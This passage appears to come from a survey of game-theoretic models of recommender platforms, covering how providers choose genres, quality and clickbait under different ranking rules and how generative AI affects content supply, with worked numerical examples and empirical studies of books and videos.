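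The platform's problem is also harder to solve when users can leave. If only providers can leave, an efficient method can guarantee about 37 percent of the best result. Huttenlocher and colleagues prove that if users can leave too, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed percentage unless P = NP. The proof uses cases where each user accepts two providers but can watch only one, and each provider needs every user who accepts it, so two providers who share a potential viewer cannot both stay. The platform then has to find the largest group of providers with no potential viewers in common, which is hard even to approximate.

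Huttenlocher and colleagues offer two practical methods. The first forms communities of users and providers with similar tastes. If every user has enough close neighbours, this method guarantees a fraction of the best result, but the guarantee is weak, at less than 2 percent with three-dimensional embeddings and users who need a match of at least 0.5 out of 1. The second starts with the providers who have the fewest potential viewers and gives them as many of those viewers as it can, since popular providers can more easily do without some. It has no guarantee but did well in simulations, including many where the myopic policy did badly.

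Real users probably tolerate an occasional bad recommendation, so a total collapse is less likely than the model implies.

### Gradual growth and decline

In *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025), each group of users or providers moves part of the way, in each period, towards the size that its current satisfaction or exposure can support. If 100 providers get enough exposure to support 50, and the group closes a fifth of the gap each period, 90 remain after the first period. A larger group of providers serves users better because the platform has more items to choose from.

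Kiyohara and colleagues prove that the myopic policy is still the best choice, or close to it, if growth improves every group of providers at the same constant rate. It can fail when the rates differ. Suppose sports videos are worth 0.6 to a user no matter how many people make them, while science videos are worth 0.4 now but would be worth 0.9 if more people made them. The myopic policy shows only sports, so the science group shrinks and never grows large enough to become the better choice.

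Their alternative, the look-ahead policy, estimates the group sizes that each set of recommendations would produce and picks the set that would serve users best at those sizes. In a simulation with 20 groups on each side, it served users better than the myopic policy. Even recommending groups at random did better than the myopic policy, although softmax had done worse in the simulations of Mladenov and colleagues. When groups change gradually, any extra exposure helps a provider group grow, but with a viability threshold, extra exposure doesn't help a provider that stays below it.

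The results were less clear when tastes came from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The myopic policy did better than random recommendations, and the look-ahead policy ended up about level with the myopic one. A mix of 60 percent look-ahead and 40 percent myopic did best. The viewing data were real, but Kiyohara and colleagues simulated how the groups grew and shrank, and they measured value by how much of a video people watched.

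### Telling providers what users want

The models so far treat what each provider makes as fixed. In a longer paper, *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), the same researchers imagine a platform that could have any provider make anything. Such a platform would spread providers across users' tastes, much as a city might spread out its fire stations. Real platforms cannot dictate what providers make, but they know more than any single provider about what users want and what others already supply.

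*Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023) proposed that platforms use this knowledge to send prompts, which suggest a kind of item and promise the provider an audience for it. In the model, providers choose the content with the highest expected payoff, which is their estimate of their skill multiplied by the audience they expect. If a provider underestimates either, it may never try the content that would suit it and its users best.

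Suppose a provider earns 30 from snorkelling videos. It rates its skill at scuba videos as 0.5 and expects an audience of 40, which would earn it only 20. In fact, its skill is 0.8 and the audience would be 70, so it would earn 56. If the platform promises an audience of 70 and the provider believes it, the provider expects to earn 35 and switches. It then discovers that its skill is also higher than it thought.

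A provider who half trusts the platform would expect an audience of 55, halfway between its own estimate and the promise. Its expected payoff would be 27.5, so it would stay with snorkelling. The platform could promise more, but would lose trust when the audience turned out smaller. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the platform first build trust by correctly predicting the audience for the provider's current videos. If the provider still doubts its skill too much to switch, the platform can suggest easier intermediate steps that build its confidence.

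Prompting many providers at once is harder, because the platform cannot promise the same users to all of them. Prasad and colleagues calculated the best joint plan for small simulated platforms and compared it with the best policy without prompts. With 5 providers, 50 users and 20 kinds of content, prompts raised average welfare by 10.7 percent over ten periods. With 10 kinds of content, the gain was 5.8 percent. In simulations based on MovieLens, with 10 providers and 100 users, the gain was about 3.5 percent. The gains varied widely across simulated platforms.

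These calculations assume that providers believe every promise and that their payoff equals the value users get. The calculations are also far too slow for a real platform. In one MovieLens case with 50 kinds of content, the software had not found a workable plan after 12 hours.

Providers might also refuse a prompt for strategic reasons. Boutilier and colleagues describe two providers who split the same audience. Both would gain if one made something slightly different, but the first one asked may refuse in the hope that the platform will ask the other to take the risk.

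## Which kinds of content get made: genres, niches and the average taste

Most of the models so far give providers a short list of topics or fix what each provider makes, but a video can mix topics in any proportion, such as football with a little comedy. In 2022 two research groups independently let providers choose any point in the embedding space, where a high inner product between a user and an item means a good match. Jagadeesan and colleagues studied how production costs affect what providers make, and Hron and colleagues studied how the recommendation algorithm affects it.

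### Direction and length

Jagadeesan and colleagues model an item's embedding as an arrow whose direction is the item's genre and whose length is its quality. If the first number in an embedding measures football and the second measures chess, then (1, 0) is a football video, (2, 0) is a better football video, and (1, 1) is half football and half chess. Embeddings have no negative numbers, so a longer arrow in the same direction suits every user at least as well.

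The platform uses the best-match rule, also known as hardmax. A provider's profit is the number of users it wins minus its production cost, which is the item's length (its quality) raised to the power β. Doubling the quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and multiplies it by eight if β is 3.

This game never has a pure equilibrium. If two providers tie for a user, either can win that user by improving its item very slightly. If there are no ties, a provider who wins users can save money by making its item very slightly worse. Providers therefore choose at random, and there is always an equilibrium in which they all use the same probabilities. Jagadeesan and colleagues define providers as specialising if these probabilities cover more than one genre.

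### When the middle genre stops paying

Suppose two providers compete for two users, one who cares only about football and one only about chess. If both providers make the middle genre, an item of quality q is worth q/√2, or about 0.71q, to each user, and the better item wins both users. Let F(q) be the chance that the rival's quality is below q. A provider's expected profit is then 2F(q) − q^β.

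In a mixed equilibrium, every quality that a provider sometimes chooses must give the same expected profit. An item with almost no quality attracts no users and costs almost nothing to make, so that profit must be 0. This gives F(q) = q^β/2, which reaches 1 when the item costs 2, the combined value of both users to the provider.

Now let one provider make a pure football item of length r. It is worth r to the football fan, so it beats any middle item of quality below √2 × r. It wins the football fan with probability (√2 × r)^β/2, as long as this is at most 1, and never wins the chess fan. The expected profit is

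r^β × (2^(β/2 − 1) − 1),

which is negative when β is below 2, zero when β is 2 and positive when β is above 2. The table shows the cheapest football item that is certain to win the football fan.

| β | Length | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A middle item has to be √2 times as long as a football item to give the football fan the same value, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much. This is less than twice the cost for twice the users when β is below 2, but more than twice the cost when β is above 2, in which case a provider does better to aim at one user. When β is 2 or less, a provider also gains nothing by making items that lean only partly towards football, so making the middle genre is an equilibrium.

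### The general condition

Users with similar tastes are easier to please with the same content. For two equally large groups whose tastes differ by an angle θ, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that providers start to specialise when β exceeds 2/(1 − cos θ). This threshold is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees.

Their condition for any set of users assigns each item of length 1 a list containing its value to each user, raised to the power β. It then compares the product of the numbers in each list with the products for weighted averages of the lists. An equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when no weighted average has a larger product than the best single item.

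In the football and chess example with β = 4, the middle item's list is (1/4, 1/4), which has a product of 1/16. The average of the football list (1, 0) and the chess list (0, 1) is (1/2, 1/2), which has a product of 1/4. Providers specialise because the average has the larger product. With β = 1, the middle item's list is (0.71, 0.71), which has a product of 1/2, and no average has a larger product.

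The condition depends on how costs combine, not on the number of providers. The example measures length as the square root of the sum of the squared football and chess numbers. If the cost depended on their sum instead, the threshold would fall from 2 to 1. If it depended only on the larger number, a provider could add chess to a football video at no extra cost, and there would always be an equilibrium with one genre.

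When all providers make the same genre, that genre maximises the product of the users' values. With two football fans and one chess fan, its direction is (0.82, 0.58), where the first number is football and the second is chess. The direction of the average taste is (0.89, 0.45). The shared genre gives chess more weight because the product is zero if any user gets nothing.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold for users in the MovieLens film ratings. It generally fell as they used longer embeddings, which capture more differences in taste. A platform's choice of embedding length may therefore affect how much providers specialise. The exercise used real users' ratings, but it did not test whether film-makers behave as the model predicts.

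### One genre or infinitely many

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, with two groups of equal size and under some smoothness conditions, an equilibrium has either one genre or infinitely many. This rules out an equilibrium above the threshold in which some providers make only football and the rest make only chess.

Suppose two providers each choose between pure football and pure chess at random, with equal odds. Half the time they choose the same subject, and the fan of the other subject gets nothing from either item. If a provider adds a little chess to its football video, it wins the chess fan outright whenever its rival also makes football. This costs almost nothing and gains the provider an extra quarter of a user on average, so pure football and pure chess cannot be the only genres.

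With two providers and β of at least 2, one equilibrium spreads the items along a quarter-circle from football to chess. Every item has length (2/β)^(1/β) and costs 2/β to make. An item at angle φ from pure football wins the football fan with probability cos²φ and the chess fan with probability sin²φ. The probabilities add up to 1, so every item wins one user on average and earns an average profit of 1 − 2/β. With β = 4, the length is 0.84 and the profit is 0.5.

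Profit is zero when there is one genre, because providers can compete only on quality and spend everything they earn on it. When their genres differ, a small improvement wins fewer users from rivals, so providers have less reason to spend more. Profit per provider shrinks towards zero as more providers join, since they share a fixed number of users.

Jagadeesan and colleagues left the effect on user welfare to later work, but their formulas allow a comparison in this example. With β = 4, each user gets 0.67 on average in the quarter-circle equilibrium. If both providers were confined to the middle genre, they would compete harder on quality, and each user would get 0.75. Users are better off with a variety of genres only when β is above about 20.

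### A game about exposure alone

In what Hron and colleagues call an exposure game, every item has length 1 and costs nothing, so providers choose only a direction. They want the largest possible share of users' attention. The platform uses softmax, which shows item i to a user with probability

exp(score of i/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score/τ) over all items.

The score is the inner product, and τ is the temperature. If two items score 0.9 and 0.7, the better one gets 88 percent of the exposure at a temperature of 0.1 and 55 percent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, softmax becomes hardmax. A high temperature can represent exploration by the platform, or users who scroll past the top item.

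Even without production costs, providers may never settle on what to make. Suppose equal numbers of users want football, chess and cooking, and the platform uses hardmax, which shows each user the item that suits them best. If provider A mixes all three topics equally, its item is worth 0.58 to everyone. Provider B can mix just football and chess, which is worth 0.71 to fans of either, and win both groups. A can then win two groups by mixing mostly football with some cooking. Whatever one provider makes, the other can win the two groups that the first serves worst. In a pure equilibrium, each provider would therefore need at least two-thirds of the users, which is impossible.

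A mixed equilibrium always exists, but softmax does not guarantee a pure one either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), which studies competing platforms that choose which AI models to offer, proves that a little randomness cannot create a pure equilibrium when the hardmax game clearly lacks one. Softmax also lacks the exact potential that made providers settle under the Shapley mediator, unless its output does not depend on relevance, as *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves.

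### How exploration draws providers together

Suppose four providers compete for equal numbers of football and chess fans. If all four make the middle genre, each gets 25 percent of the exposure. The table shows what happens to a provider that switches to pure football.

| Temperature | Exposure to football fans | Exposure to chess fans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 22.5% |
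| 10 | 26% | 24% | 24.6% |

At the low temperature, the specialist takes most of the football fans and gains overall. At the higher temperatures it loses overall, because many football fans still see the middle items and it gives up some exposure to chess fans.

When the temperature is high, a small rise in an item's score adds about the same exposure whichever user it comes from. A provider therefore does best by raising its total score across all users, which it does by making content for the average taste. Hron and colleagues prove that at a high enough temperature, if every provider does this, none can gain more than a tiny amount by changing. At low temperatures, a provider has reason to cater only to users it has a realistic chance of winning. Providers then tend to make content close to the taste of one group of users, shifted slightly towards those a rival might take.

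The pull of the average taste is weak at very high temperatures. The football specialist in the table loses 10 percent of its exposure at a temperature of 1 but only 1.5 percent at a temperature of 10. A provider who enjoyed making football videos, or was better at them, might well accept the smaller loss.

Providers who care about engagement as well as exposure also converge at high temperatures, but not on the average taste. In the model in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024), a provider gains more from a user who likes the item more. The numbers in an item's embedding can add up to at most 1, so an even mix of football and chess is worth 0.5 to each fan, compared with 0.71 in an exposure game. A closer match also leads the platform to show the item more often and each viewer to engage more. Acharya and colleagues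 prove that with enough rivals, each provider in equilibrium puts everything into a single feature (one of the numbers in the embedding).

They also considered a simpler rule that shows items in proportion to their scores. With 70 football fans, 30 chess fans and ten providers, seven making football and three making chess is an equilibrium. Each provider gets ten viewers, and a provider who switched from football to chess would get only 7.5.

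Acharya and colleagues then simulated 360 games using tastes from MovieLens. Providers took turns making their best available move. With softmax, the providers settled in every game at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and in 342 of the 360 at 0.01. With hardmax, they settled in only 269. Lower temperatures led to more specialised content and higher user welfare, which in this model equals engagement. At a temperature of 100, all providers chose the most popular feature.

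### Auditing an algorithm before launch

Because A/B tests miss how providers respond, Hron and colleagues propose auditing a new recommender before deployment. The platform trains it on past data, simulates providers who compete for exposure under it, and examines the content they make.

They tested this on film ratings from 943 MovieLens users and data on the musical tastes of 13,698 users of LastFM, a music service. They simulated 10 or 100 providers, who changed their items in small steps until no further step helped. At a temperature of 1, the providers gathered around the average taste on both datasets, with either number of providers and with embeddings of either 3 or 50 numbers. At lower temperatures, only small groups of providers converged.

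The audits also looked at gender. Men made up 71 percent of the MovieLens users, and the simulated films suited men more with embeddings of 50 numbers than with embeddings of 3. On LastFM, longer embeddings favored music closer to what male artists already made, so female artists would have had to change their music more. Hron and colleagues suggest that a more flexible model lets providers target groups more precisely. A platform that tested only prediction accuracy could miss this effect.

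The audits show what the algorithm would reward if providers behaved as the model assumes. Hron and colleagues could not compare these predictions with what real providers did, because platforms rarely give outside researchers the necessary access.

### Whether randomness adds variety

In the search games of Ben Basat and colleagues, random ranking made authors' pages more varied. The apparent conflict with these results comes from different starting points. In their main example, both authors had been writing only about football, and randomness added variety by rewarding a mixed page on football and chess, which has broad appeal. If providers have already spread out into niches, the same reward for broad appeal brings them closer together.

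The effect of randomness also depends on where the platform adds it. If a search engine picks at random between two good football pages, the results for chess searches don't change, so an author who moves to chess still gets all of those readers. A recommender with a high softmax temperature also shows football items to chess fans, which reduces the chess specialist's exposure.

Exploration can also affect the amount of content providers make. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* finds that stronger exploration increases content production but slightly lowers user satisfaction, while too little exploration makes the catalogue poorer in the long run. A larger catalogue could still contain fewer kinds of content.

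### What providers can see and control

Both models from 2022 assume that providers know every user's taste and can place an item anywhere in the embedding space. Hron and colleagues say that full control may be their least realistic assumption. A video maker can change the subject, title or length of a video but often cannot tell how this will move its embedding. Popular providers can learn this by trial and error. However, the model holds the recommender fixed, and a platform that retrains its recommender may move the embeddings while providers are still learning.

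Providers also learn mostly from people who already see their work. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models a provider that gets feedback only from its own audience. Such a provider, if it specialized in football, might never discover that chess fans would have liked its other ideas. Exploration could help by bringing in new viewers. Models that assume fully informed providers leave out this benefit.

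*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models providers who follow a simple rule instead of calculating strategically. They move towards the tastes of users who like their work and away from the tastes of users who dislike it. Users' tastes also change, moving towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Lin and colleagues prove that if every provider always has some chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too quickly, then from almost any starting point users and providers eventually form one cluster or two opposite ones. The proof does not show how long this takes.

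Showing each user only the k best-matching providers can prevent this outcome. With 20 providers and k = 5, four separate clusters can last forever, though the proof does not guarantee that they will form. In simulations, including some based on MovieLens, measures meant to diversify recommendations made polarisation more likely. These measures give users more variety at first, but in this model they also expose everyone to the same influences.

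### When the platform misjudges tastes

Providers respond to the platform's estimates of users' tastes, which can be wrong. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) studies regularisation, the penalty on large values that keeps a recommender from fitting noise. The penalty shrinks the estimated taste for rare kinds of content the most, because the platform has the least data on them.

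Suppose a user's true taste is 0.8 for popular content and 0.6 for niche content, and the catalogue has 90 popular items and 10 niche ones. Without noise, a penalty of 10 gives estimates of 0.72 and 0.30, while a penalty of 90 gives 0.40 and 0.06. If the catalogue is fixed, the platform shows the user a popular item under either penalty, which is the right choice and is worth 0.8. A strong penalty even helps, because noise is then less likely to put a niche item first.

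If providers can adapt, they make items that align with the estimated taste. These items are worth 0.97 to the user under the weaker penalty but only 0.88 under the stronger one, where they contain too little niche content. Wang and colleagues find that for users who prefer popular content, the best penalty is generally weaker when providers respond than when the catalogue is fixed. For users who prefer niche content, the penalty should be small in both cases. Their tests on MovieLens and Amazon reviews also favoured a weaker penalty, but the providers were simulated.

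Exploration can change the platform's estimates as well. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign changed what the algorithm recommended after the campaign ended. The share of celebrity content rose by a relative 1.7 percent for the most affected fifth of users. The experiment measured what people were shown, not whether providers then made more celebrity content.

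Generative AI can also move the mix of content away from what users want. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models providers who can all use the same AI tool, and in equilibrium none of them strictly prefers to work by hand. If the mix matched demand exactly, no subject would offer an extra reward for handmade work, so providers would use the tool and shift the mix towards what it tends to produce. The mix can therefore match demand only if the tool's output already does, under any of the model's payment schemes.

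## How good the content is: effort, clickbait and cheap production

In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, providers choose quality as well as genre, and the platform can see how good each item is as soon as it appears. Real platforms have to learn this from users' responses, so the benefit of a provider's effort today comes mostly later, as more exposure for its next items.

### Why effort fades when the platform learns slowly

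Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues studied how much effort providers make when they anticipate this delay (*Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, 2023). In each period of their model, every provider posts a new item, one user arrives, and the platform picks a provider for that user before it sees the new items. The platform uses Hedge, a standard method for repeated choices. It occasionally picks a provider at random, but otherwise it adds up what each provider's past items would have been worth to this user and applies softmax to the totals to get the probability of picking each provider. Hedge's learning rate, η, is the inverse of the softmax temperature, so a low rate spreads exposure more evenly. If two providers have totals of 30 and 20, softmax gives the first 73 percent of the exposure when η is 0.1 and 52 percent when η is 0.01.

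Hedge requires the value of every item, including those that nobody saw. A related method called EXP3 uses only the responses to items the platform showed. In its standard form, it divides each observed value by the item's chance of being shown, so an item worth 0.5 with a one-in-four chance counts as 2. This stops rarely shown providers from falling behind merely because the platform has less data on them.

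Designers usually lower the learning rate over time, often in proportion to 1/√t after t periods, so that a few recent results don't have too much influence on the choice of provider. They can then guarantee that users' average value approaches what the best fixed rule for choosing providers would have given them. But this guarantee is relative to the items providers post, so it holds even if all of those items are bad.

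Suppose two providers have equal records, an item of quality q costs q² to make, and a display next period is worth 90 percent as much to a provider as one now. The item raises its provider's chance of a display in each later period by about ηq/4. After discounting, these gains add up to about 9ηq/4, so the provider does best with a quality of about 1.1η. If η is 1/√t, that quality is about 0.11 after 100 periods and 0.011 after 10,000.

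Hu and colleagues prove that equilibrium effort falls towards zero under both Hedge and EXP3 with the usual learning rates, whatever the number of providers. User welfare falls with it. Keeping the learning rate high isn't a simple fix, because the game may then have no pure equilibrium in which all providers behave alike. Real platforms are unlikely to use exactly these methods, but any system that reacts slowly to changes in quality gives providers a similar reason to put in less effort.

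### Dropping providers who post poor items

Their solution is to set a minimum quality and permanently stop recommending any provider who falls below it. In the example with two providers, each expects half the displays, worth 0.5 per period. An item of quality 0.67 costs 0.45, which leaves a profit of 0.05. A provider who posts something worthless saves 0.45 once but loses the 0.05 profit in every later period, and after discounting, those losses also add up to 0.45. If the minimum is just below 0.67, both providers therefore meet it in every period except the last, when they have no future exposure to lose.

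Competition between similar providers lowers quality here because each has less exposure to lose when more of them share it. With ten providers, each expects an exposure of only 0.1 per period, and the highest minimum quality they will accept is about 0.3. If the platform instead promised all the exposure to one provider, it could demand a quality of 0.95.

This simple rule also requires every provider to make the same genre, which serves users badly if their tastes differ. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a version that gives each provider its own target. Suppose football and chess are equally popular, there are two providers, and cost is the fourth power of quality. Users get 0.58 on average if both providers must make the middle genre, and 0.82 if one has a football target and the other a chess target.

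Both versions assume that the platform can measure every item exactly, including items it showed to nobody. It is an open question whether a similar rule works when the platform has only the responses to items it recommended, as with EXP3. The platform also has to know providers' costs and how much they value future exposure, since providers will accept exclusion if the minimum is too high. If it relied on noisy data such as likes, the platform would sometimes permanently ban a provider who had worked hard.

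### Quality and clickbait together

If the platform measures quality by engagement, a provider can also reach the minimum with a sensational headline. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let providers choose both an item's quality and its tricks, meaning anything that raises engagement but makes the item worse for users. Tricks might include offensive language on Twitter, or whatever keeps people watching videos on an app after they stop enjoying them.

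In a simple case of their model, engagement is quality plus tricks, and a user's value is 1 + quality − tricks, so an item made with no effort is worth 1. A provider pays 1 for each unit of quality and earns 1 each time its item is shown. Users reject anything worth less than 0, and the platform knows which items they would reject. The table shows the equilibrium for two providers under different ranking rules.

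| Ranking rule | Average quality shown | Average tricks shown | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, if tricks are free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, if tricks cost half as much as quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tricks take no effort to add, ranking by engagement leads providers to make items as good as they would under ranking by quality, but users get no net benefit. Each provider adds tricks until the user would only just accept the item. To add more, the provider must also improve the item, so the best items contain the most tricks.

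Random ranking gives providers no reason to make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it still leaves users better off than ranking by engagement whenever all users tolerate tricks equally and an effortless item has some value to them. If an effortless item is worthless, users get no benefit under either rule.

The table also shows that quality falls when tricks take more effort, because providers then put more of their total effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that a platform could raise quality by publishing its ranking formula, which would make it easier for providers to work out how to game it. But in this example users are slightly better off when tricks take more effort, because they see fewer of them. Higher quality alone is therefore a poor argument for publishing the formula.

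For a platform that earns money from engagement, ranking by engagement can be better or worse than ranking by quality. With free tricks, engagement ranking produces 2.33 units of engagement in the example, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. But when users differ in how much trickery they tolerate, it can produce less engagement than quality ranking. Providers then tend to target one group at a time, and because each group offers only a small reward, they invest little in quality. In one case with ten distinct groups, Immorlica and colleagues show that average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking but still 0.67 under quality ranking.

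Differences between users can also favour engagement ranking. In a version based on watch time, users in two groups with fairly similar tolerance did better under engagement ranking than under random ranking, probably because an item that the less tolerant group will just accept is more than good enough for the other group. When the groups' tolerances were far apart, random ranking could again be better.

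All these comparisons treat ranking by quality as an ideal, because platforms rarely observe quality directly. Platforms could approximate it by asking a sample of users to rate an item.

Immorlica and colleagues tested one prediction, that quality and tricks rise together, using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their feeds. They measured tricks by how angry readers judged the author to be, and quality by the number of likes. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological ones, but there was no clear relationship for non-political tweets in chronological feeds. The test is weak because likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the correlation could simply mean that anger attracts likes.

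### Giving unknown providers a fair test

New providers have to decide how much effort to put in before the platform knows anything about them. If they expect few people to see their work, they have little reason to make it good. The platform then finds that newcomers' work is mostly poor and tests fewer of them, which lowers their effort further. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, proposes to break this cycle with a guaranteed number of views and a published pass mark. A provider who passes gets much more exposure afterwards.

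The pass mark must be set where effort makes a difference. Suppose the test is ten views, and a newcomer's video engages 20 percent of viewers.

| Engaged viewers needed to pass | Chance of passing | Gain from engaging 21 percent instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 89% | 1.3 percentage points |
| 3 of 10 | 32% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 7 of 10 | 0.1% | 0.03 percentage points |

A pass mark of 3 rewards the improvement most. If a platform raised the mark to 7 to demand better work, it would get less effort, because hardly anyone could expect to pass.

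The guaranteed views should also come early. Their timing doesn't affect the result of the test, which depends on how many people respond, but providers value exposure more the sooner it arrives. With the same discount of 10 percent per period, one view in each of the first ten periods is worth 6.5 immediate views to the provider. Delaying them by ten periods would cut this to 2.3.

Nguyen adds a cash bonus for passing, a kind of payment the next section covers. The argument is entirely theoretical and assumes that providers cannot fake the responses, though a shill could easily manipulate ten views.

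### When the best item should not get everything

A platform that can rank items by quality must still decide how much exposure to give each rank. Economists have studied the same problem as how to divide prize money in a contest. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, work out the best division when providers are equally skilled and differ only in the quality they choose.

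If the platform cares only about the quality of what users are shown, it should give all the exposure to the best item. This holds whether production costs rise quickly or slowly with quality. It may not hold if the platform also cares about the quality of everything else on the site, perhaps because those items affect its reputation. The table shows the equilibrium for ten providers when an item's cost is the square of its quality.

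| Who gets the exposure | Average quality of items shown | Average quality of all items posted |
|---|---|---|
| The best item gets all of it | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| The best gets half, and all but the worst share the rest equally | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All but the worst share it equally | 0.32 | 0.31 |

In every row, competition leaves providers with no expected profit, so their total spending on production is the same. When only the best item gets exposure, some providers spend a lot and most spend very little. Sharing the exposure makes their spending more even. Because doubling an item's quality quadruples its cost, the same total spending produces more quality when it is spread more evenly. As the number of providers grows, the average quality under the winner-takes-all rule becomes a smaller fraction of what the best rule would achieve.

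This advantage disappears if costs rise less than proportionally with quality. Giving everything to the best item is then optimal on both measures. If costs are exactly proportional to quality, the average quality of posted items is the same under every rule that gives nothing to the worst item.

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that, for a platform that cares about both measures, the best rule always gives the top item at least as much exposure as any other, the middle items equal shares, and the worst item none. The worst item must get none because otherwise a provider could make no effort and still earn something. If all ten items in the example had equal exposure, nobody would make any effort. A platform that gave a quarter of the weight to the quality shown and the rest to the quality posted would prefer the rule in the middle row to either of the others.

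### AI as a competitor and as a tool

In these models, better work always takes more effort. Generative AI lets a provider make a passable text or video with almost no effort, and it was trained on other providers' work.

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this competition as a contest for attention. Each provider's share of attention equals its share of all content, measured by quantity and quality. The amount of content AI produces depends on how much human work it can learn from.

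Suppose AI makes as much content as all the human providers together, and human costs are proportional to output. AI then gets half the attention whatever the humans do. The humans compete for the other half, so they produce half as much as before. Total content stays the same, but half of it now comes from AI.

Yao and colleagues prove that, when there are large audiences and many providers, competition from AI can reduce total human output only by a limited factor, which depends on how efficiently the AI uses its training data. They describe this as a kind of symbiosis. The result depends on their assumption that AI produces less when people produce less. In *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024), by contrast, human content creation eventually stops on every topic, and a provider can only try to delay this.

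Yao and colleagues also let providers switch to AI themselves, at no cost. Under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which the least efficient providers switch and the rest continue by hand. More of them switch when the AI is stronger or when more providers compete for the same audience. If providers work on several topics, they may keep switching back and forth without reaching an equilibrium. In one example, provider A switches to AI, so B faces more competition and produces less content. The AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to working by hand and B switches to the AI.

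In their simulations, total human output fell as AI improved, and so did the combined payoff of the people still working by hand. But their average payoff rose, because AI had driven out their less efficient rivals. The simulations assume that all AI users get the same result for free and that nobody works to improve it. Later models are more flexible about quality. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), for example, allows AI content to be better or worse than human work.

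### What happened to books

Books offer the clearest evidence so far on volume and quality. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They also found that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. The average book had fewer ratings, lower star ratings and worse sales ranks than before, mainly because of the growing share of AI books.

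Readers can ignore books they don't want, so a lower average does not mean they were worse off. The number of modestly successful books rose. Reimers and Waldfogel used a statistical model of demand to estimate how much the AI books added to the total value readers got. In one version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they put the gain at 7 percent in 2025, and in the other they call it modest.

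They also found that most of the gap between AI books and others came from differences between their authors rather than from the use of AI. This is broadly what Yao and colleagues would predict if the authors who turned to AI were mostly those whose books would have sold less anyway. Authors who had published before the AI boom released more books than before, and their output without AI stayed stable. This group so far shows little sign of the predicted fall in human work, though authors may take longer than three years to give up.

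*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026, none of which disclosed whether AI had written any part. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but still sold on a commercial scale. The results of both studies depend on how accurately software can detect AI text.

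Competition may mostly harm providers who keep working without AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* cites a 2026 study by Kim, Jin and Lee, which found that providers who had not adopted AI lost an especially large amount of attention.

### Testing a flood of new videos

Bookshops charge for each title, and buyers can check the reviews first. On a free video feed, users have to test the videos themselves, and they don't gain time as uploads increase. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, argue that this could overwhelm the kind of trial that Nguyen recommends. They discuss explainer videos, which became fashionable in September 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. People asked the model to write programs that drew the videos.

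Zou, who makes science videos professionally, reports that the team used to need five days to make a five-minute video and can now make three to five a day. The two authors have no platform data on how many such videos people uploaded, so their account of the wave is based on their own observation.

Suppose a trial passes 90 percent of good videos and 10 percent of mediocre ones. If 5 percent of uploads are good, 32 percent of the videos that pass are good. If mass production lowers the share of good uploads to 0.05 percent, less than 0.5 percent of the videos that pass are good, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

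When more videos share a fixed number of trial views, each video also gets a less accurate test. Zou and Xu simulated a platform with three rounds of trials, which at first gave each video 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers. The number of good videos stayed the same while total uploads grew. At three times the original number of uploads, nearly all the videos that passed the last round were still good. At ten times, only about 12 percent were, and at a hundred times, about 0.1 percent. If providers designed the extra videos to do well in trials, the share of good ones fell to 7 percent when uploads had only tripled. These numbers depend on settings that Zou and Xu chose for illustration. With one setting changed at a time, good videos lost their majority at anywhere from about three to forty times the original number of uploads.

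The platform could keep the trials accurate by giving them more of its users' time. But if trials initially take up 10 percent of viewing, ten times as many uploads would bring that to 100 percent. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect established accounts first and make it harder for new ones to get noticed. Platforms could also limit uploads. In September 2023 Amazon limited self-publishing accounts to three new books a day, which still allows each account over a thousand a year.

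## Exposure and money as payment to providers

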